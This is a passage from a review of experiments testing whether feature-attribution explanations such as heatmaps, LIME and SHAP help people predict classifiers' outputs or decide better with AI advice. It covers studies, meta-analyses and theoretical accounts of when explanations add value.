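For a model with 93.5% accuracy and a person with 95%, $A$ is 89%, so an explanation can add at most 11 points. If the researchers select cases so that the model is wrong half the time, $A$ is 50% however good the person is, and an explanation can add up to 50 points.

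Balancing the cases this way doesn't entirely remove the problem, because people and models often find the same cases hard. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human participants. A language model given only the task and the class names matched more than 70% of a classifier's outputs on several balanced datasets, so it must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The crowdworkers who scored 75% after studying random highlights may have benefited from the same overlap.

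### Are weak experiments to blame?

Defenders of attributions can reply that these experiments were too weak to detect a benefit. A rough calculation supports them up to a point. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of people's scores was about $\sigma = 11$ points. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$ points, an experiment with that much variation needs about

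$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{1900}{\delta^2}$$

people per group. That means 19 people for a gain of 10 points, 76 for a gain of 5 and 475 for a gain of 2. Pruthi and colleagues had about ten people per group. Hase and Bansal had even fewer for most combinations of method and dataset, although comparing each student with their own earlier score made their test more sensitive. Neither experiment can rule out a useful benefit.

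Weak designs are common in this field. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance*, almost half of the saliency map studies in the review did not report statistical analyses. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) criticises user studies for drawing conclusions that go beyond the people they tested. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluations in only 128 of the 18,254 papers it searched. Weak designs can produce false positives as well as miss real effects, so they are no reason to trust the positive results more than the null ones.

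Experiments that train one model to predict another's outputs suggest that highlights contain some information that people did not pick up. Pruthi and colleagues trained one BERT model to copy another's outputs on 1,000 film reviews. When trained without highlights, it matched 91.5% of the other model's outputs on new reviews. It matched 93.9% when trained with attention highlights, 92.6% with integrated gradients and 91.3% with LIME. If attention highlights improved people's accuracy by the same 2.4 points, an experiment would need more than 300 people per group to detect the gain.

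However, machine students are an imperfect model of human learning. Their training directly pushes their attention towards the highlighted words, which can't be done with people. They may also benefit for the wrong reasons. With 4,000 reviews, a simpler student network gained 7 points from attention highlights and 6 from highlights that only encoded the label by their position. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) optimises explanations for teaching machine students. Its user study tested plausibility, meaning whether the explanations resembled human ones, but didn't test whether they helped people predict the model's output.

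Arora and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that weak study designs don't explain the failure to find a benefit, at least for LIME and integrated gradients on the classifier it tested. It addressed the complaints about memory and passive learning, used a task on which people had few opinions, and had about 25 people per group. For LIME, the confidence interval for the effect on guessing runs from −5.5 to +5.4 points, which makes a large benefit unlikely. More importantly, the word list clearly improved editing under the same conditions, so the experiment could detect a useful explanation. LIME and integrated gradients produced no such improvement once the highlights were gone, though small benefits remain possible.

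In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) suggest calculating, before an experiment, how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with all the available information than with none. If the difference is small, no explanation can help much, so a null result is weak evidence against the one being tested. The method is for decisions, but the same reasoning applies to simulation. People in the balanced film review tests were 25 or more points short of perfect prediction, so those null results were not due to a lack of room for improvement. The attributions may also have been inaccurate, a possibility that Baer and colleagues investigated by varying how correct the attributions were.

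### Large language models as the model and as the participant

All of these experiments used small classifiers. Researchers have hardly tested whether attributions help people predict a large language model's output. Boyle and colleagues asked people which attributions for GPT-4o mini were more helpful, but didn't ask them to predict its output. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted GPT-4's answers, but they used explanations that GPT-4 had written itself. Other recent studies use a language model in place of human participants.

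*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether explaining a language model's answer to one question about a Wikipedia passage helps GPT-5-mini predict the same model's answer to a different question about that passage. The test covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini saw the passage, the first question and the model's answer to it, and made predictions for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without an explanation. The attributions were computed with a version of SHAP for generated text and presented in a fixed template that named the passage's most influential sentence, its most influential word or both. The table shows how much each explanation increased the percentage of exactly correct predictions.

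| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence and its top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Hong and Roth conclude that single words provide too little context and that sentences are a better unit for this task. The wording also seems to matter. Naming the top word as well as the sentence reduced the gain, even though it gave the predictor more information. When another language model rewrote the attribution more fluently, the gain fell to about 2 points. Some of these effects may therefore reflect how GPT-5-mini responds to a particular phrasing, and people might respond differently.

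An explanation can also help because it contains information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18 points, so about three quarters of its benefit was not specific to Llama.

Poché and colleagues found that language models, like people, tend to answer the question themselves instead of predicting the model's answer. When the language models simulated a classifier of film reviews, their predictions matched the true label almost every time, with or without explanations. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. LIME attributions gave one simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, a small but significant gain. Explanations of all kinds helped most when the task was hard, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance.

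More capable predictors don't necessarily benefit more from explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, to predict how two Qwen models would respond to altered prompts. The Qwen models' written explanations did not improve these predictions. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

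## Whether attributions help people decide with a model's advice

People can use a model's advice well without being able to predict the model's output. A radiologist who has a model's prediction for an X-ray only needs to decide whether to accept it, and a heatmap might help by showing that the model relied on the wrong part of the image. As in the meal experiment, the heatmap's own benefit is how much better people decide with the prediction and the heatmap than with the prediction alone.

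Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested all three conditions. Crowdworkers judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. The model was a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word, and it was 87% accurate. Each condition had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in blue, without showing whether each word counted toward genuine or fake.

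| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People who saw a prediction and a heatmap were right 21 percentage points more often than people working alone. The prediction and the heatmap each accounted for about half of that difference. A single sentence about the model's accuracy helped at least as much as the heatmap.

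### More agreement or better judgement?

In this task, people could improve simply by accepting more of the model's advice. Suppose a model with two possible outputs has accuracy $a$, and a person accepts a share $t$ of its predictions without any sense of which ones are right. The person's accuracy will be

$$A = ta + (1-t)(1-a).$$

People with heatmaps accepted 78.7% of the predictions. With $a = 0.87$, the formula gives an accuracy of 71.2%, and their actual accuracy was 72.5%, so their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones added only about one percentage point. These figures correspond to accepting about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

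Lai and Tan also tested a placebo that highlighted randomly chosen words. People with random highlights accepted 73.4% of the predictions, significantly more than people with no highlights. The real heatmap raised acceptance further, which Lai and Tan take as a sign that people got useful information from the weights. But sensible-looking words may just be more persuasive than random ones.

Statements about accuracy had a similar effect, even when they falsely described the model as no better than chance. People accepted more advice when they read that the model was about 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times".

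### When the model is no better than the person

Accepting more advice improved people's decisions because the model was far more accurate than they were. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that this was true of nearly all the earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help. In those experiments, the model alone was also more accurate than the person and the model together, so people would have done best to accept every prediction. Bansal and colleagues argue that explanations for decision-making should aim for complementary performance, where the pair does better than either alone.

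They therefore chose tasks in which people and the model were about equally good. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The model in each task was a version of RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the most influential words. For the law school questions, the researchers wrote short justifications themselves, because they found no software that could produce reasonable ones. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each condition. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and earned a bonus that they could not get by always agreeing with the model.

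The comparison group saw the model's prediction and its confidence. In the beer task, this group was right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the model alone. People who also saw LIME highlights were right 88% of the time. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy for books or law school questions either. One of the researchers also marked the most convincing phrases in each review by hand, but people who saw these highlights were no more accurate.

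The averages combine opposite effects. For beer reviews and law school questions, explanations of the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, people who saw highlights were about five points more accurate when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the model's mistakes in that task and learned to rely on it less.

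The model's confidence score was already a useful guide to its mistakes without the highlights. The model made seven mistakes in the 25 beer reviews where it was least confident and one in the other 25, so anyone who double-checked only the low-confidence predictions could have caught seven of the eight errors. Bansal and colleagues tried to build on this by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever confidence was low. People disagreed with more of the low-confidence predictions, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

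### Choosing between two models

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter tested a different kind of decision. Their 796 participants chose which of two models more accurately predicted prices for Airbnb listings in New York. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, so the second was less accurate in New York. Participants compared the models on ten listings, with a bar chart of feature scores for each model. Depending on the group, the bars showed SHAP scores, the weights of a ridge or lasso regression (two kinds of linear model), or random numbers as a placebo.

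| Scores in the bar chart | Correct choices, 19 numeric features | Correct choices, 8 more features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

People shown SHAP scores were right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people shown random bars as a placebo on the same data. The SHAP scores themselves therefore added about nine points, whereas a comparison with guessing would have shown a gain of almost 20. With the smaller set of features, they added only three. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the people shown random bars chose whichever model had the smaller error on the screen, which was the right choice for six of the ten listings. Ridge regression had the best result on one set of features and the worst on the other, so a test on either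 set alone would have been misleading.

These participants were choosing a model, as a developer might, and never had to accept or reject advice about a particular case, so the result can't show whether attributions make people accept wrong advice.

### Rejecting wrong film genres

*A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021) found that highlights can help people reject wrong advice. In the study, 200 crowdworkers checked the genres that logistic regression classifiers had assigned to films based on plot summaries. Each film had two or three genres, and participants had to decide whether all of them were correct. At least one genre was wrong for half of the films. Each participant checked ten films with each of four versions of the interface.

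| Interface | Correct decisions | Accepted the genres |
|---|---|---|
| Genres only | 57.7% | 73.3% |
| Genres and confidence | 57.7% | 74.3% |
| Genres and highlighted sentences | 60.4% | 69.7% |
| Genres, confidence and highlighted sentences | 62.2% | 71.0% |

Highlights alone made people accept fewer genres, but the gain in accuracy was not significant. When people already had confidence scores, adding highlights raised accuracy by a significant 4.5 points. Bansal and colleagues found no benefit in the same comparison. Qu and colleagues suspect that people used the scores to decide how to treat the highlights, as a quick check when confidence was high and as a reason for doubt when it was low. People with both aids did concentrate more on some genres than on others.

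When a classifier chose the wrong genre, the highlights often showed that it had a bad reason. For one film labelled "Crime", the most strongly highlighted sentence described an insurance agent with a problem. The classifier had probably reacted to the word "agent", which a reader can easily see is not evidence of crime. Such mistakes may have been common, because the classifiers were weak and looked at words without their context. Even so, the published rates imply that people who saw both highlights and confidence scores accepted about 59% of the wrong labels, compared with 67% for people who saw only confidence scores.

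### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest positive results come from people doing tasks close to their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 product images. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI score for how likely the inspected item was to be faultless. In one of the two conditions, workers also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be.

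Workers with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for workers with the score alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on defective and on faultless products. Workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for the other group, and took no longer per image. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and 73% of the workers with heatmaps did better than that.

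In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays each. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. These figures imply that radiologists raised false alarms on about 23% of lesion-free X-rays with heatmaps and 32% without. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions.

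### Clinical advice and other recent experiments

Optometrists showed a similar weakness when judging referrals for glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024) asked 87 optometrists how urgently patients needed to see a specialist about glaucoma. The correct answer depended on whether and when the patient later had surgery. Optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 58% with the AI's prediction. They were right 60% of the time when the prediction came with the names of the three features with the highest SHAP scores, and 62% when it came with a scorecard that showed how the points added up. The differences between the three kinds of AI support were not significant, and the AI alone was right in 80% of these cases.

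With the SHAP features, however, optometrists accepted 92% of the wrong predictions, compared with 77% for predictions shown alone. The difference was significant, but its size is uncertain because each optometrist saw only one wrong prediction per condition.

The table separates the two ways an explanation can help. The film figures compare showing highlights and confidence with showing confidence alone. Those figures, and the glaucoma figures for correct advice, are derived from the published averages.

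| Task | Accepted right advice, without → with attribution | Rejected wrong advice, without → with attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 82% → 83% | 33% → 41% |
| Factory inspection | 94% → 99% | 86% → 97% |
| Chest X-rays | 72% → 82% | 58% → 51% |
| Glaucoma referrals | 71% → 75% | 23% → 8% |

Only the factory heatmap clearly helped with both. It marked a spot that workers could compare within seconds with the picture of a faultless product. The glaucoma display listed items such as "Low MD", a visual field test result already in the patient's record. Knowing that the AI had used this result gave optometrists little reason to doubt its conclusion.

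Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have also found little benefit from attributions, though few tested attributions directly. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications. Feature-based explanations did not improve their accuracy compared with the other conditions. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to decide differently, improved accuracy, but people found them harder to understand.

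Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied a system that assessed used-car prices from photographs and technical specifications. Some of the 240 participants saw what the system had concluded from each source, which resembles an attribution with only two parts. When the two conclusions agreed, people accepted the advice more often, even though the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Seeing the conclusions conflict did not change people's decisions. Written explanations made people more accurate.

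Written explanations did not have this benefit in a study of medical diagnosis described by DHInsights, a health technology publication. Diagnostic accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations from a large language model and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. For visual reasoning tasks, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise reports that most of the gain came from the prediction, and it found no significant differences between the kinds of support added to it.

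### Averages across many experiments

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find that people perform much better with explained advice than with no advice, but that the explanation itself adds little or nothing. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles. People performed 0.59 standard deviations better with explained predictions than without advice (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79), and 0.07 better with explained predictions than with predictions alone (−0.15 to 0.30). In the beer task, where the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about six points, an improvement of 0.07 standard deviations would be less than half a point.

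That average covers very different explanations, including rules, similar examples and even a confidence score. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations could still matter in some studies even though the average is near zero. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reported the most harmful result, but it tested if-then rules, not attributions.

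Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 27 articles. In the comparison of predictions with and without explanations, which included 7,706 participants, explanations added only a small benefit. Even that average may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias from weaknesses in design or reporting tended to report larger gains. Haag found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

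A larger meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) included 370 measured effects, about half of them from conditions with explanations. Guo and colleagues report that it found explanations did not significantly improve decisions. But only 10 of its 74 studies included conditions in which people learned whether their decisions had been right, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). Without such feedback, people have little chance to learn which explanations accompany bad advice.

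### What an explanation can add

Guo and colleagues offer a theory of why explanations help in some tasks and not in others. They start with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often every combination of information and truth occurs. Let $s$ be the truth, such as whether a review is fake, and let $u(a,s)$ be the value of taking action $a$ when $s$ is true. With information $V$, the ideal decision-maker achieves on average

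$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s) \mid V=v\right]\right].$$

The inner part is the value of the best action given what the decision-maker has seen, and the outer part averages this value over everything they might see.

Now let $X$ be the case, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $Z$ the explanation. As in the argument by Chen and colleagues, the explanation adds nothing about the truth once the rest is known, so the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from it:

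$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}.$$

An explanation can therefore raise accuracy only by helping people use information they were neglecting, such as something they overlooked in the case or something they knew but failed to act on.

To measure how much people neglect, Guo and colleagues collect their decisions without the explanation, $A^H$, and calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do from those decisions alone. The gap between this and the best possible result is the room for improvement:

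$$\Delta_{\text{compl}} = R_X - R_{A^H}.$$

Showing the ideal decision-maker both people's decisions and the explanation may close part of the gap. That part is $R_{A^H,Z} - R_{A^H}$, the new information that the explanation provides by itself. To close the rest, the explanation would have to draw people's attention to something in the case.

The same explanation can be valuable in one task and worthless in another, depending on how accurate people are without it. Suppose that half of the reviews are fake and that an explanation contains a clue that is right 80% of the time. One person is right 60% of the time without the clue, another is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the clue's. When the first person disagrees with the clue, the clue is more likely to be right, so following it raises their accuracy to 80%. The second person is more likely to be right than the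 clue when they disagree, so they do best to ignore it, and their accuracy stays at 90%.

### The hotel and sentiment studies reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to the hotel study and the two sentiment tasks. Every review is unique, so an ideal decision-maker could get a perfect score by memorising the answers. To prevent this, the researchers grouped similar reviews and explanations and checked that the results also held for reviews left out of the calculation. They also used a statistical model to estimate how much each explanation changed people's accuracy.

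| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Highlights for the predicted answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Beer reviews | Highlights for the predicted answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
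| Beer reviews | Highlights for both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |

In the hotel task, people's decisions without explanations captured about a fifth of the available value. The heatmaps and similar reviews each contained roughly 26–39% of the value that people were missing. In the sentiment tasks, people already judged well, and the explanations contained almost no information beyond their decisions, except for highlights for the predicted answer in book reviews. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the lack of benefit before anyone ran the sentiment study.

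The random heatmap complicates this account because it contained no information about which words mattered, yet people gained seven points from it, compared with ten from the real one. The information people were neglecting was mostly the prediction itself. They were right about 62% of the time with a bare prediction but would have been right 87% of the time if they had accepted every prediction, so anything that made the model more convincing improved their decisions. This is consistent with the theory, which covers any neglected information, but most of the gain did not depend on the content of the explanation. The reanalysis is also a weak test of a theory meant to make predictions, because it fits only two studies whose results were already known.

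The theory can also explain the factory results. The image contains all the evidence that a component is missing, and a heatmap can help a worker who overlooked that evidence find it by marking the place. In an example with chest X-rays, by contrast, Guo and colleagues calculated that LIME and SHAP explanations added little information to what was already in decisions derived from radiologists' reports. Such explanations would have to help by directing radiologists to something in the image. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing the explanation that best supplies the information they missed.

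## How the type and difficulty of the task change the benefit

People lack different information in different tasks, and a heatmap can supply only some of it. In *How explainable AI affects human performance*, Müller reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications that had appeared by early 2024 to find out when saliency maps for images help. In 47 of these studies, researchers compared showing people a saliency map with showing them no explanation.

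| Result reported in the study | Number of studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Maps helped | 26 | 55.3% |
| Maps made no difference | 33 | 70.2% |
| Maps did harm | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to 155% because many studies had mixed results and count in more than one row. Müller warns against reading much into them. A study in which maps helped overall but did harm in a single condition counts equally as a benefit and a harm, and the shares don't reflect how large either effect was. The 55.3% is therefore not the chance that a map will help in a new task.

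### Judging the model or judging the image

The task mattered more than the method used to make the map. Müller separates tasks where people judge the model, for example by predicting its output, from tasks where they classify the image themselves with the model's help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues made the same distinction in their two versions of the meal task.

When people judged the model, maps helped most reliably with finding biases. With maps, people more often noticed that a model relied on the wrong evidence, and they were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale. Maps helped when a model had learned a misleading association, but not when it had learned from wrong labels or when researchers had reset some of its weights. In the last two cases, people tended to ignore the maps and go by the predicted label.

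Maps helped less often when people judged the image itself. They did not help people guess the age of a face, probably because people already knew where to look for wrinkles but not how to estimate age from them. Maps can help when people mainly need to know where to look. Experienced chess players chose better moves with one kind of map of the board, but worse moves with two other kinds, which marked too few or too many squares. Seeing maps during training also helped people learn to tell similar categories apart.

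The two types of task also differ in when maps help. When people judge the model, maps help mostly on the images it gets wrong, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. People tend to expect the model to succeed on images they find easy, and a map can show them that the model relied on an odd part of the image.

When people have to judge an image themselves, attribution maps help mostly where the model is right, because the maps then direct them to useful evidence. When doctors examined eye images for diabetic damage, the maps improved their diagnoses if the disease was present but led them to see disease in healthy eyes.

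There is less evidence about judging images. Müller cites five publications, but in two of them people predicted the model's output, which Müller elsewhere classifies as judging the model. The factory experiment is also an exception, because heatmaps helped workers both accept the AI's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones.

### One instruction, three problems

Tasks with the same instructions can differ in what people need to find out. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments in which people studied a classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new images. Each experiment had three rounds, and each round had five training images and seven test images. The training images stayed on screen during the test so that people didn't have to memorise them. The test images had no attribution maps.

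In the first experiment, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias. In the second, the classifier distinguished two plant families by their leaves. Overall leaf shape did not separate the families, so participants had to learn a subtle difference in the veins or edges. In the third, participants had to work out why ResNet-50 confused red foxes with kit foxes. The wolf and fox classifiers misclassified half of the images shown, so participants who named the right animal every time would score only 50%.

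About 240 people took part in each experiment, roughly 30 in each of eight groups. One group had no maps, and another had placebo maps that marked whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the model. The other six groups each saw maps made by a different attribution method. The table shows each group's average accuracy over the three rounds, with results in bold if they were significantly better than those of the group without maps.

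| Map during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5%** | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | **74.9%** | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0%** | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | **83.4%** | 58.7% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |

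The best maps raised accuracy by 21 points for wolves and huskies and by 10 points for leaves. For foxes, no method made a significant difference, and average accuracy was lower with five of the six methods than with no map.

The most useful method also changed with the task. Grad-CAM marks broad regions and occlusion covers the image one patch at a time, so both suit a large area such as a snowy background. Plain gradients score individual pixels. Colin and colleagues suggest this suits the fine veins of a leaf but breaks a background into confusing speckles. SmoothGrad, which reduces the speckling by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image, was the only method that helped significantly in both tasks.

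Colin and colleagues argue that the maps failed with foxes because a map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which properties of those parts mattered. If a map highlights the background, viewers can see that it is snow, and if it highlights the edge of a leaf, they can compare it with the edge of another. But if it highlights the ears of both foxes, viewers still don't know whether the model responded to their shape, their width or something else.

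To test this explanation, the researchers used software that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare the areas that each method marked in the two classes. The maps helped less when these areas were more alike, and the marked areas of the two foxes were very similar. Neither an automatic measure of the maps' correctness nor their visual complexity explained the failure.

The correlation is less conclusive than it looks because its 18 combinations of method and task cover only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. For example, the wolf classifier followed one simple rule, while the fox classifier's mistakes may have had many causes, leaving no rule for people to discover.

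Maps can fail to help even when the background caused the model's error. Müller describes an experiment by Shen and Huang (2020) in which people guessed which wrong label a model had given an image. Maps made their guesses less accurate, both when the background caused the error and when the model confused similar-looking categories. In the wolf experiment, by contrast, people saw the same bias repeatedly and could learn it.

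If the problem is that maps don't show what the model recognised in the marked area, adding that information should help. Some researchers have combined maps with similar example images or with names for what the model recognised. These combinations worked better than maps alone in all the studies of them that Müller found. However, most of these researchers were presenting a new method and may have chosen tasks that suited it.

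### Text without obvious cue words

Highlighting words in a text can have the same limitation as highlighting parts of an image. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested explanations of three detectors that judge whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. Two were versions of RoBERTa, with 99% and 92% accuracy on the texts used. The third used a small language model and had 74% accuracy.

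The 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, followed the same four phases as Hase and Bansal's students. They predicted a detector's decisions before and after seeing explanations for other texts. The researchers chose test texts whose explanations had something in common with the ones participants saw, so that participants had a fair chance to apply what they had learned. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation helped them understand the detector's decision.

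| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | p-value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.55 | 3.06 |
| Anchor (if-then rules) | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.00 | 2.57 |
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.60 |

No method significantly improved people's predictions, and LIME, the method people rated highest, made their predictions significantly worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the task may explain these results. Film reviews contain words such as "terrible" that indicate the answer on their own, whereas a detector may respond to how often a common word occurs or how a sentence is built. A reader could not tell from a highlight on "the" which of these properties mattered.

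This is plausible, and it fits the results for fake hotel reviews, where LIME highlights did not help people guess the output either. But the experiment included no task with obvious cue words for comparison. When Hase and Bansal used a similar design with film reviews, which have many such words, LIME improved predictions by only one point. So highlights can fail even when a text has obvious cue words. People also predicted about 70–75% of the detectors' decisions correctly before they saw any explanation, so the decisions were not completely obscure to them.

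A lack of cue words also doesn't explain why LIME made people's predictions worse. LIME showed only ten words per text, while SHAP scored every word. LIME also did no better than random scores in one automatic test of correctness. Either of these could have misled people, but the study was too small to separate their effects from that of the task's difficulty. No group repeated the predictions without seeing explanations, so the effect of practice is unknown.

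### When checking is cheap

In decisions, difficulty also affects whether people bother to check the model's advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. In its simplest form, the idea is that a person checks the advice when

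$$pB > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $B$ is the value of a correct answer and $C$ is the cost of checking. This assumes that checking always leads to the right answer. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a reward of 50 cents justifies up to 10 cents' worth of effort, but a reward of one cent justifies only a fifth of a cent's worth.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI. In most of the studies, the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a route to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The table shows how each change affected overreliance.

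| Change | Mazes | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the route on the maze | small (10 × 10) | no clear change |
| Draw the route on the maze | medium (25 × 25) | no clear change |
| Draw the route on the maze | large (50 × 50) | lower |
| Give written directions instead of a drawn route | medium and large | higher |
| Colour the route blue after it crosses a wall | large | lower, at 0% |
| Raise the reward from 1 to 50 cents | large | lower |

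Following a drawn route saves people a long search in a large maze, but in a small one they can find the exit about as easily as they can check the route. Written directions such as "left, left, up, right" contain the same information, but people have to trace them step by step. They accepted wrong advice about as often with these directions as with no explanation. Showing the route drawn in blue eliminated overreliance, though only 15 people saw it. For medium mazes, the estimate suggested a benefit but was too uncertain to establish one.

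In the last study, people chose between a fixed reward with no explanation and a smaller reward with one. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one, and about 17 more for a drawn route in a medium maze than in a small one. They evidently valued explanations that saved them effort.

These results don't show that ordinary heatmaps reduce overreliance, because a feature attribution, unlike a drawn route, isn't a proposed solution that anyone can test. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that highlights on images and sentences give incomplete information about the model, and that people can't necessarily tell from SHAP scores whether a prediction is correct.

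### What a highlight can verify

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* generalises the point. It argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. It compares a good explanation to the solution of a hard computational puzzle, which is slow to find but quick to check.

Even a weak AI is useful if people can check its answers perfectly. If the AI is right with probability $a$ and a person who has to solve the problem alone is right with probability $h$, their joint accuracy is

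$$A = a + (1-a)h.$$

An AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. If the AI were also right 80% of the time, they would reach 96% together. These figures assume that the person does as well on the problems the AI gets wrong as on the ones it gets right.

Feature attributions rarely let people check a prediction from the highlighted text alone. If an AI answers "Ulm" to the question of where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may conclude that the film was disappointing.

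Highlights sometimes reveal that a prediction was based on a bad reason, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. First, a wrong answer often comes with a believable reason. Second, an answer with a bad reason may still be right, so the person has to solve the problem from scratch. Some predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, can't be verified when they are made, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

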